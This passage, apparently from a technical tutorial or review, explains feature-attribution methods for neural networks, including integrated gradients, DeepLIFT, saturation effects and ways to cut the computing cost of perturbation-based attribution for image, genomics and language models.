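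The film review with "masterpiece", "funny" and "warm" shows what the signs add. The classifier returns a positive label if the text contains "masterpiece" or both of the other words:

| Pair | Other word absent | Other word present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "masterpiece" and "funny" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "masterpiece" and "warm" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "funny" and "warm" | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The positive scores show that "masterpiece" can stand in for either of the other words, and the negative score shows that "funny" and "warm" each have an effect only when the other is present. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 rank the words but don't show either relation. Each draw takes up to four forward passes per pair, so on a photograph it makes sense to score only pairs that earlier results suggest may interact, such as two patches whose effects both grow as the masks keep less of the image.

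## Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as alternatives

Methods that remove features in combination can take thousands of forward passes because they use only the network's outputs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also use the network's weights. They compare the input with a baseline and work backwards through the layers to score every feature at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of features.

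### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues move all the features together in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, and average each feature's gradient along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The single-removal score has the same form, except that only feature $i$ moves and the others keep their full values. For the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1), the straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the features sum to $2\alpha$:

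| Part of the path | Output | Gradient for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 | Rises from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1/2, so each feature scores 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the scores sum to the total gap of 1. At (1, 0.4), the path reaches the ceiling when $\alpha$ is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The scores are therefore 0.71 and 0.29, whereas removing one feature at a time gives 0.6 and 0. In this network, surplus evidence lowers every feature's score but never to zero.

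Completeness holds because the slope of the output along the path is the sum of the features' gradients, each multiplied by that feature's difference from the baseline. Integrating this slope over the path gives the total change in the output.

In practice, one averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the total gap. With five points in the example ($\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), only two lie on the slope, so each feature scores 0.4. The scores add up to 0.8, which is less than the total gap, so five points are too few. A correct sum is weaker evidence that there are enough points, because errors in different features can cancel.

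Any other path from the baseline to the input also gives complete scores, but it can divide the credit differently. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The Shapley value averages the scores over all paths that switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores when their values and baselines are equal.

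### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the flat region by replacing gradients with finite differences. They run the network on the input and on the baseline, which they call the reference, and record how far each unit's value differs between the two runs:

| Unit | Value at (1, 1) | Reference value at (0, 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $i_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
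| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The contribution $C_{\Delta x \Delta t}$ is the part of the difference in unit $t$ that DeepLIFT credits to unit $x$. The multiplier is this contribution per unit of difference in $x$:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If $x_i$ affects $t$ through the hidden units $y_j$, then

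$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

For a linear step, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear step with one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the Rescale rule divides the difference in the step's output by the difference in its input. In the example this gives:

1. From $h$ to $y$, the weight is −1.
2. From $z$ to $h$, the Rescale rule gives −1/−2 = 1/2.
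3. From $i_1$ to $z$, the weight is −1.
4. The chain rule multiplies these: (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2.
5. The score of $i_1$ is its multiplier times its difference, 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

The same steps give $i_2$ a score of 1/2. With an ordinary gradient, the factor in step 2 would be 0 because the ReLU is flat at $z = -1$, so the whole product would be 0.

Finite differences also prevent sudden jumps in attribution scores. For a ReLU that returns 0 until its input passes 10, the gradient multiplied by the input jumps from 0 to 10 at that point, although the output barely changes. The DeepLIFT score rises gradually from zero with the output.

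### How closely the two methods agree

Ancona and colleagues show that the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with the gradient of each nonlinearity replaced by its average slope between its reference and actual values. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. The results can differ because an average of products is not generally equal to the product of the averages.

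In their tests, the two methods correlated very highly except on a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together. They illustrate the problem with the function $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 2. The scores sum to 4, but the output differs from its reference value by only 2. They advise against using this version on networks with such multiplications. Sarpong and Commey also list attention layers among the components for which the correspondence between the methods fails.

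DeepLIFT scores can also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that agree on every input:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1) both return 1, and with a reference of (0, 0) the scores are:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, on $f$ or $g$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
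| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) on $g$ | 2 | −1 |
| Single removal, on $f$ or $g$ | 1 | −1 |

Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as independent of the implementation, but this example shows that it is not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) correctly lists DeepLIFT among the methods that depend on the implementation.

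Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, which means it gives identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. This guarantee applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, including the intermediate points on the path from the baseline to the input. Hao found that the method can produce qualitatively different heat maps for hand-built networks that are nearly identical.

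### When one feature takes all the credit

Neither integrated gradients nor the Rescale rule handles $\min(i_1, i_2)$ well when the inputs are unequal. At (3, 1), the second feature is smaller along the entire straight path, so the gradient for the first feature is always zero and integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 1. Single removal correctly identifies both features as necessary.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the Rescale failure with a network that computes the minimum of two inputs as $i_1 - \max(0, i_1 - i_2)$. At (3, 1), the first input contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while the second contributes 1. This calculation ignores that the second input affects the ReLU's output only because the first is present.

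Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative parts of a nonlinearity's input difference, $\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta x^-$. It measures the effect of each part with and without the other, and averages the two results. For a nonlinearity $f$ with reference input $x^0$, the positive part gets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

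and the formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the signs. In the example the ReLU receives +3 from the first feature and −1 from the second. The positive part raises its output by 3 alone and by 2 when the negative part is present, an average of 2.5. The negative part changes it by 0 or −1, an average of −0.5. The first feature's total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the second's is also 0.5, because the network subtracts the ReLU's output.

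RevealCancel can also give credit to inputs that had no effect. Suppose a unit fires only if its total input exceeds 2, and it receives +5 and −4. The total is 1, so the unit does not fire, and Rescale gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them 1.5 and −1.5, because the positive input alone would have made the unit fire. If such inputs are noise, Rescale is the better choice.

The maximum also causes trouble, in this case with redundant features. If a max pooling layer receives 5 and 4, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives them scores of 5 and 0, because the first value is larger along the whole path. Removing one feature at a time gives scores of 1 and 0. Neither method shows that the second feature alone could keep the output at 4. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to handle such layers, and their digit classifier has none.

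### What the DeepLIFT experiments compared

Shrikumar and colleagues ran their digit-erasing test on a convolutional network with 99.2 percent accuracy, using 1,000 test images of the original digit and an all-zero reference. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds between the original and target digits more than the other methods did, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

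They infer that saturation is uncommon on these digits because integrated gradients did no better than the gradient multiplied by the input. They used only 5 or 10 points on the path, but both settings gave similar results, so more points would probably not have helped. If they are right, RevealCancel's advantage on this task must come from something other than handling saturation, such as its treatment of opposing evidence.

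The test on DNA used the simulated sequences described earlier, which contained GATA1 motifs, TAL1 motifs, both or neither in equal proportions. The network learned three tasks, which were to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect when both were present. For each sequence, the researchers found the five best matches to each motif and added up the attribution inside each match. A good method should credit TAL1 on the TAL1 task and the task that requires both motifs, but not on the GATA1 task.

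- Guided backpropagation wrongly credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task.
- The gradient multiplied by the input jumped suddenly at a certain match strength, so weak matches could get too much credit.
- Integrated gradients, Rescale and the gradient multiplied by the input sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less on the task that requires both motifs.
- RevealCancel had no such misses. The cleanest version used it only in the fully connected layer and used Rescale in the convolutional layers.

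The misses fit the minimum example, because a detector for both motifs is limited by whichever motif has less evidence. When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel spread the credit across all of them, whereas removing one motif at a time would give each copy zero credit if the detector were perfect.

In both experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues compared only methods that send a signal backwards through the network and did not include single-removal scoring. The results support DeepLIFT over other methods of that kind. The case against in-silico mutagenesis rests instead on the two-feature example and the computation its forward passes require.

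### Saturation along the path

The straight path crosses the sloping region but may lie mostly on the plateau. This is harmless in the two-feature network because the gradients on the plateau are exactly zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) examines whether it is also harmless in trained image classifiers.

They split the path at $\alpha^*$, the first point where the logit has covered 90 percent of the total gap. Left IG integrates the gradients up to that point and Right IG integrates the rest, so the two add up to ordinary integrated gradients. The averages below come from ImageNet photographs, 2,500 of them for the first two columns. The last three columns measure how much better it is to remove pixels from the bottom of a ranking than from the top, so higher is better:

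| Network | $\alpha^*$ | Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | Left IG | Full IG | Right IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

On Inception-v3, the part of the integration path where the logit made the last 10% of its rise produced attributions about 2.5 times as large as the part where it made the first 90%. Gradients can be large even where the output is flat, because their positive and negative effects can cancel.

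Those effects can be real. For example, the output of $\min(1, i_1 + i_2) + 5i_3 - 5i_4$ with all four features at 1 is flat from the halfway point of the path, yet $i_3$ and $i_4$ have gradients of 5 and −5 along the whole path. Integrated gradients gives them 5 and −5, which are exactly their single-removal scores. Left IG stops at $\alpha^* = 0.45$ and gives them only 2.25 and −2.25. A large Right IG is therefore not proof of noise.

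Better evidence comes from the removal test, where rankings from Right IG did worse on all three networks. Its scores also changed more when the researchers added slight noise to the image. Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the left part and leaves out a tenth of the total gap. They also advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the scores.

Walker and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual weight. Their method, integrated decision gradients, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path:

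$$IDG_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot \frac{df}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Gradients on a perfectly flat stretch then contribute nothing to the attribution. The method also places more of its sample points where the output rises quickly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, it beat integrated gradients, Left IG and two methods with curved paths on all 12 combinations of network and test. For ResNet-101, its area under the deletion curve was 0.108, compared with 0.148 for Left IG and 0.181 for integrated gradients (lower is better). Walker and colleagues did not compare it with occlusion or random masking.

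They claim that the method keeps completeness when the network's output never decreases, but the formula does not support this. For $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1), the output has a slope of 2 over the first half of the path, so each feature scores 1 × 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1 over the whole path. Multiplying each score by the output's total change and dividing by the sum of the scores restores completeness without changing the ranking.

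### Changing the path

Other researchers keep the ordinary gradients but replace the straight path. *EAP-GP* (2025) does this for circuit finding, which scores the connections between a network's internal components to find which ones produce a behaviour. The straight path between the original and corrupted activations often stayed in saturated regions because it is set without regard to the network. *EAP-GP* builds the path step by step, choosing each step to bring the network's output closer to its output on the corrupted input.

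Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, derive the integration path from the image. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then add them from largest to smallest, so broad structure appears before fine detail. They report cleaner attribution maps and better scores than existing path methods on several image datasets.

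However, a new path can bring back the saturation problem. Suppose a 2-by-2 image has $i_1 = 1$ in the top left corner, $i_2 = 0.4$ in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so each nonzero pixel is a separate component. If the path adds the components one at a time, starting with $i_1$, the network $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ reaches its maximum before $i_2$ appears. The scores are then 1 and 0, instead of the 0.71 and 0.29 that the straight-line path gives. An attribution map may therefore look clean because it leaves out redundant evidence.

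*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) criticises integrated gradients with an example in which the whole path lies in a flat region and every score is zero. But the output is then the same at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to attribute. The example is better read as a warning about the baseline, because a baseline that produces the same output as the input cannot explain that output, whatever path connects them.

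### What the scores can replace

Integrated gradients with 50 points requires 50 gradient computations for a photograph, whether it scores 196 patches or 50,176 pixels. DeepLIFT requires two forward passes and one backward pass. For a large input, both methods take considerably less computation than single removal. Completeness also ensures that their scores cannot all be zero when the total gap is nonzero.

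Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both require access to the network's internals, and every score depends on the baseline. A feature that already has its baseline value still scores zero. Integrated gradients also runs the network on unusual inputs, such as dimmed photographs or word vectors scaled halfway to zero, which correspond to no word.

The scores are also harder to verify. In the two-feature network, adding or removing features always changes the output by 0 or 1, but both methods give each feature a score of 1/2. Ancona and colleagues point out that scores from backpropagation methods in general are difficult to relate to any change in the output. Scores of 1/2 also don't imply that the features are redundant, because integrated gradients gives the same scores for the product $i_1 i_2$ at (1, 1), where both features are necessary.

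Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are therefore most useful for choosing which removals to test. If a feature has a high score under either method but a single-removal score near zero, another feature may be compensating for its removal. Removing all such features together, as in the earlier group tests, can confirm this.

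## Counting and reducing the forward passes

Testing one suspected group of features takes one forward pass, but searching for groups with no prior guess can take billions. The count depends on the number of features $N$, how many the method removes at a time, and how many replacements it tries for each.

### How many passes each method takes

Removing each of the $N$ features in turn takes $N + 1$ forward passes, one for the full input and one for each feature. Testing every pair adds $N(N-1)/2$ passes, and testing every subset takes $2^N$ in total. Going through the features in one random order takes $N - 1$ passes if the outputs for the baseline and the full input are already stored.

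| Input | Features | Single removals | Extra passes for all pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 224 × 224, by pixel | 50,176 | 50,177 | 1.26 billion | about $10^{15104}$ |
| The same image, in 16-pixel patches | 196 | 197 | 19,110 | about $10^{59}$ |
| Context of 20 sentences | 20 | 21 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

When a 15-pixel square window moves 5 pixels at a time, its positions overlap, and it fits into 42 positions in each direction, or 1,764 in all. The last position ends at pixel 220, so the scan misses a four-pixel strip along two edges unless the user pads the image.

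Each base in a DNA sequence can be replaced by three others. A sequence of 1,000 bases therefore has 3,000 single mutants and about 4.5 million double mutants, because each of the 499,500 pairs of positions has nine combinations. Short sequences also require many passes when the dataset is large. Dash and Bornelöv (2025), in *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, studied promoters with 80 variable bases, so each has 240 single mutants. Scoring all the single mutants of the 71,103 promoters in their test set would take about 17 million passes.

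Averaging over several fillers multiplies the count again. Prediction difference analysis moves its 10-pixel window one pixel at a time, which gives about 46,000 positions on a photograph of this size, and tries ten fillers at each. That is roughly 460,000 passes, which fits Ancona and colleagues' report that the method can take hours for a single image.

### Time, money and waiting

Suppose a rented graphics processor (GPU) runs 1,000 images per second and costs 2 dollars an hour. These are round figures chosen for the arithmetic, and a real network may be much faster or slower. Explaining 10,000 photographs would then cost:

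| Method | Passes per image | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal of 196 patches | 197 | 33 minutes | $1.09 |
| 15-pixel square, moved 5 pixels at a time | 1,765 | 4.9 hours | $9.81 |
| Single removals and all pairs of patches | 19,307 | 54 hours | $107 |
| 100 random orders of patches | 19,502 | 54 hours | $108 |
| Single removal of every pixel | 50,177 | 139 hours | $279 |

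No forward pass in these methods depends on the result of another, so one can group the altered images into batches and run them on many machines at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation, which determines the price. With 54 GPUs, the pair test finishes in about an hour and still costs 107 dollars. Larger batches also make a single GPU more efficient, until they use up its memory or processing capacity.

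Methods that choose each step from the result of the last cannot be spread out in this way. The search for sufficient input subsets by Carter and colleagues tests 196 removals in its first round, 195 in the next, and so on down to one, for a total of 19,306 passes. Removing every patch and every pair takes the same number of passes, but the search must run its 196 rounds in sequence. Extremal perturbation takes up to 9,600 steps, each starting from the mask the previous step produced.

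Even a small job can take a long time on modest hardware. *DeepFun* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a web server that predicts the effects of DNA variants and runs on four processors. Scoring one variant takes about 5 seconds, while mutating every base within 200 bases of it takes about 20 minutes. The server therefore accepts only one variant per mutagenesis job, and Pei and colleagues advise users to score the variant first and keep only the predicted properties that it changes by more than 0.1.

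### Forward passes against backward passes

In *fastISM*, Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) timed mutagenesis and gradient methods on DNA networks. The table gives their results in seconds per 100 sequences of 1,000 bases. Basset has one output here, while BPNet has 1,001 outputs, a binding signal at every base and a total count.

| Network | Plain mutagenesis | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, 50 steps |
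|---|---|---|---|
| Basset, 1 output | 27.36 | 0.04 | 2.34 |
| BPNet, 1,001 outputs | 46.09 | 41.49 | 4,399 |

On Basset, mutagenesis took almost 700 times as long as one gradient and 12 times as long as integrated gradients. On BPNet, integrated gradients took 95 times as long as mutagenesis. A forward pass returns every output of the network, so one pass on a mutated sequence shows the mutation's effect on the whole binding profile. A backward pass starts from one output and must be repeated for each of the others. Gradients therefore need far less computation when a classifier has one class to explain, but perturbation can need less when a network has a thousand outputs of interest.

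### Why redundancy raises the bill

Detecting redundancy takes more forward passes because it requires removing features together. Testing every pair of patches as well as every single patch takes about 98 times as many passes as testing single patches alone. Finding three interchangeable patches this way means testing groups of three, of which there are 1,235,780. At 1,000 images per second, testing them all takes 21 minutes for one photograph, while the single removals take a fifth of a second.

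Longer inputs require more computation because there are more combinations to test and each pass takes longer. In *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*, Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021) give the time complexity of mutating $m$ positions at a time in a sequence of length $n$ as $O(n^{m+1})$. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the computation by 4 for single mutants and by 8 for double mutants.

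Random masks and random orders avoid this growth because the user decides how many to draw. But a small sample gives less precise estimates because it contains few cases where all the substitutes are missing.

A large dataset sometimes already contains the needed combinations of features. Dash and Bornelöv compared single-mutation scores for 2,177 copies of the yeast motif IME1 that occurred without the motif UME6 and 365 copies that occurred with it. Their network predicts higher expression when IME1 is present alone and much lower expression when UME6 is also present. They did not need double mutants to find this context effect. But the two motifs can overlap, so a mutation in one may also damage the other, and sequences that contain both may differ from the rest in other ways.

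### Coarser features and coarse-to-fine search

The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is to score larger features. Scoring 16×16-pixel patches instead of single pixels cuts the number by a factor of about 255. If fine detail matters only in the important regions, one can score the 196 patches first and then the single pixels in the ten highest-scoring patches. This takes 1 + 196 + 2,560 = 2,757 passes instead of 50,177.

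The search assumes that an important pixel lies in a patch with a high score. This assumption fails when a patch's evidence for and against the class cancels out, or when the patch is redundant. In either case, the patch scores near zero and the search skips the pixels inside it.

Coarse regions are therefore well suited to testing combinations. A grid of 16 large squares has 120 pairs, so testing every square and every pair takes 137 passes, fewer than removing each of the 196 patches individually. Any region that matters alone or in a pair can then be tested at the finer level.

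Many users save forward passes by perturbing only part of the input. *ENNGene*, which presents a tool for building neural networks in genomics, warns that users usually choose this part at random or around a motif they already know, and may completely ignore important parts of the sequence. Unlike a coarse scan, this leaves most of the input without a score, which is different from a score of zero.

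### Reusing unchanged activations

Plain mutagenesis recomputes many values that a mutation does not change. Each value in a convolutional layer depends on only a short stretch of the layer below, so a single mutation changes only nearby values. Nair and colleagues' method, fastISM, stores the values for the original sequence and recomputes only those that a mutation can affect.

The example network is a version of Basset with three convolutional layers, ten outputs and an input of 1,000 bases. The filters in the first layer are 19 bases wide, so one mutation affects 19 of the 1,000 positions in that layer's output.

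| Layer | Operations per mutant, plain | Operations per mutant, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 22.8 million | 0.43 million |
| Second convolution | 220 million | 7.9 million |
| Third convolution | 23.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Fully connected layers | 5 million | 5 million |
| Total | 271 million | 15.5 million |

The method saves no computation in the fully connected layers, because every value in them depends on the whole sequence. The total operation count falls by a factor of 17. The measured time for mutagenesis on the single-output version fell by a factor of 10, from 27.36 to 2.70 seconds per 100 sequences, which is close to the 2.34 seconds that integrated gradients takes. For sequences of 2,000 bases, the time fell by a factor of 15.

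fastISM's results are exact apart from rounding, but its speedup depends heavily on the architecture. In BPNet, later filters combine values from widely spaced positions, so one mutation soon affects a large part of each layer, and fastISM was only 1.6 times faster. In a transformer with full attention, almost nothing can be reused, because every position can draw on every other from the first layer on. More can be reused if attention runs in only one direction.

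### Compressed sensing

fastISM still handles each mutant separately, as a large number of short calculations. Schreiber and colleagues combine the mutants instead. Their method, Yuzu, uses compressed sensing, which recovers many measurements that are mostly zero from a few combined ones. Laboratories do something similar when they pool samples from many people, test the pools, and work out from the pattern of results who is infected.

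Yuzu combines the differences between the mutants and the original sequence. In the simplest case, a layer's filters are one base wide, so a mutation changes the layer's output only at its own position. A single input can then include a mutation at each of the 1,000 positions, and each effect can be read separately. Each position has three possible mutations, so three of these combined inputs, called probes, replace all 3,000 mutants.

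With wider filters, the effects of neighbouring mutations overlap. If a filter covers 7 bases, then 21 different mutants can change the output at any one position. Yuzu therefore adds the mutants together with random weights and needs at least 21 probes to separate the 21 unknown effects. This works because a convolution $\varphi$ is linear. If $\Delta$ contains the differences and $A$ the random weights, then

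$$\varphi(A\Delta) = A\,\varphi(\Delta)$$

Yuzu runs the convolution on the probes $A\Delta$ and solves for $\varphi(\Delta)$ by linear regression, because the entries that can be nonzero are known in advance. This doesn't work for nonlinear layers, so before each one Yuzu adds the original sequence's values back to the differences, applies the layer to every mutant, and subtracts the layer's output for the original sequence. Once a mutation's effect can reach the whole sequence, Yuzu runs the remaining layers normally.

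The speed-up reached 1,487 times on single convolutions with filters one base wide and 95 times with filters 21 bases wide. It was more than tenfold on several complete genomics networks. Schreiber and colleagues left out of these figures the time for preparing the random weights, which a user has to do only once per network. They found that using 5 to 10 percent more probes than the theoretical minimum gave near-perfect correlation with plain mutagenesis, while using fewer than the minimum gave large errors.

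Yuzu's advantage is clearest when only a few sequences are examined at a time. fastISM was often slower than plain mutagenesis in small batches, but on Basset and BPNet it caught up with Yuzu in the largest ones. Yuzu could in principle reduce the computation needed for double mutants from $O(n^3)$ to $O(n^2)$, which would help directly with redundancy, but Schreiber and colleagues tested it only on single mutations.

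### First-order approximation

A gradient can replace the mutants altogether if one accepts an approximation. Let $x_{l,b}$ be 1 if position $l$ holds base $b$ and 0 otherwise. Swapping base $a$ for base $b$ changes the output by approximately

$$f(x') - f(x) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{l,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{l,a}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give the right-hand side for every position and base. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, report that the speedup is proportional to sequence length.

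They also report that the approximate profiles resemble the exact ones about as closely as exact profiles from different models resemble each other. That is good enough for finding motifs that any reasonable model would pick up, but it is a loose standard for explaining one particular network, because the error can be as large as the difference between that network and another.

The approximation also brings back gradient saturation. Suppose a detector returns $\min(1, s)$, where $s$ measures how well a motif matches, and the sequence has a single copy with $s = 1.5$. In exact mutagenesis, a mutation that lowers $s$ by 1 reduces the output from 1 to 0.5. The approximation predicts no change, because the gradient at $s = 1.5$ is zero. This error is most likely for the strongest motifs.

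*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes mutation-directed integrated gradients, which approximates exact mutagenesis for RNA transcripts, which can be thousands of bases long. The method averages the gradient along a path from the transcript towards a sequence of one repeated base, such as all guanines. A setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 limits how far along the path it goes. The developers tuned $\beta$ on 412 transcripts by measuring the correlation with exact mutagenesis. With 50 steps on each of four paths, one per base, the method would take 200 gradient computations, while exact mutagenesis of a 3,000-base transcript would require evaluating 9,000 mutants.

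Like ordinary integrated gradients, the method can give nonzero scores to two redundant motifs. These scores look like errors when compared with exact mutagenesis, even though they show the motifs' contribution, which exact mutagenesis misses.

### Shortcuts for language models

The computation needed for single removal grows with the square of the prompt's length, because $N$ sentences require $N$ passes and each pass processes the other $N - 1$ sentences. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of reducing this computation. It scores each sentence or paragraph by how much the log-probability of the model's response falls when that sentence or paragraph is removed.

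The first method, caching, gives the same results apart from rounding. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for a word does not depend on later words. When the tenth sentence is removed, the stored results for the first nine are still valid. Removing each of 20 sentences in turn without caching means processing 20 × 19 = 380 sentences. With caching, the model processes 19 sentences for the first removal, 18 for the second and so on down to none for the last, a total of 190. The measured speed-up was 1.6 instead of 2. Part of the difference may come from the response, which the model has to process again in every pass and which these counts leave out.

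Hierarchical removal first scores each paragraph of the prompt by removing it alone. It then builds a shorter prompt from the highest-scoring paragraphs and removes each sentence from that in turn. If a prompt has 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs and two paragraphs are kept, the first stage runs ten passes over 90 sentences and the second runs 20 passes over 19. The model processes 1,280 sentences in total, compared with 9,900 when each sentence is removed from the full prompt.

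This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. A few paragraphs usually matter much more than the rest and can dominate the correlation, so the figure does not rule out redundancy in individual prompts.

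If two paragraphs both state the answer, the search may discard both. If it keeps only one, the statement in that paragraph gets a high score. The final scores therefore apply to the shortened prompt, and can differ sharply from the scores found by removing one part at a time from the full prompt.

Using a smaller model of the same family as a proxy reduces computation the most. The large model writes the response, and the small one computes how much each removal lowers the probability of that response. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores of a 1-billion-parameter version at 0.88. In theory, these proxies reduce computation by factors of about 9 and 70. However, the two models may rely on different parts of the input. If the large model learned a fact in training and the small one did not, only the small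 one depends on the sentence that states it.

One can also use the proxy only to select which sentences the large model scores. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85 percent of those that stood out in the large model's own scores. This approach misses the other 15 percent because the large model never scores them.

Together these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy mainly by whether the fast scores ranked the same outstanding sources at the top as exact single removal did. On this measure, their methods matched ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation. ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to the outputs on prompts with random parts missing.

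However, the comparison favours single removal because it measures accuracy against exact single-removal scores. When a prompt repeats a fact, ContextCite may give credit to both copies, which counts as a mistake in this test.

### Learned explainers

A second network can learn to produce the scores in one pass. *Accelerating Systematic Prediction of Variant Effects and Sequence Interpretation with Multiplexer Models* (Tang, Shi and Zhou, 2023) describes one trained for Beluga, a version of DeepSEA that reads 2,000 bases and predicts 2,002 chromatin properties. Beluga needs 6,001 passes to score every mutation in a sequence. The new network, BelugaMultiplexer, takes only the original sequence and predicts the change in log-odds for all 6,000 mutants.

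It was 94 times faster than running Beluga on each mutant, and 13 times faster than Yuzu. The speedup is well short of 6,001-fold, presumably because one pass must produce about 12 million numbers. A simpler version that predicts only the average effect at each position was 142 times faster than Beluga.

Training the explainer also requires forward passes. Tang and colleagues used 50,000 batches of 16 new sequences, and each sequence required all 6,001 Beluga predictions. That is 4.8 billion passes, as many as plain mutagenesis on 800,000 sequences. Running the mutants directly is therefore better for scoring a thousand sequences. Training saves passes in a study of the whole human genome, which contains about 1.5 million stretches of 2,000 bases, or when many people share the trained explainer.

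The researchers tested accuracy on laboratory data for variants where one version of the DNA leads to more open chromatin than the other. BelugaMultiplexer predicted the direction about as well as Beluga did, although their scores did not match perfectly. The researchers suggest that training on another network's outputs may smooth out some of its errors. That helps when the goal is to predict biology, but an explanation of Beluga should include Beluga's errors. A user can check a learned explainer by running the actual mutated sequences through the original network for the explainer's highest scores and a random sample of the others.

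An explainer also learns how the scores it is trained on divide credit. If those scores come from single removals, it learns to give redundant features zero. *FastSHAP* (Jethani et al., 2021) instead trains an explainer to output Shapley values. It uses KernelSHAP's weighted regression as the training loss, so Shapley values don't have to be computed for the training examples first. Such an explainer can share credit among redundant features in a single pass, to the extent that it has learned to do so accurately.

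### Choosing the number of samples

Random orders and random masks leave the user to decide when to stop. The averages have a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a feature's credit from one sample to the next and $m$ is the number of samples. To estimate a score to within $\varepsilon$ with about 95 percent confidence, one needs

$$m = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

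A small pilot run gives an estimate of $\sigma$. Suppose 50 random orders of 196 patches show that a patch's credit has a standard deviation of 0.12, and the user wants its Shapley value to within 0.01. The formula gives 554 orders, or about 108,000 passes, which take 108 seconds and cost 6 cents at the speed and price assumed above. A margin of 0.02 needs only 139 orders, because doubling the margin cuts the required number of orders to a quarter.

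To decide which of two patches ranks higher, one should apply the formula to the difference between their credits in the same order, because the credits are often correlated and their separate standard deviations can give the wrong sample size.

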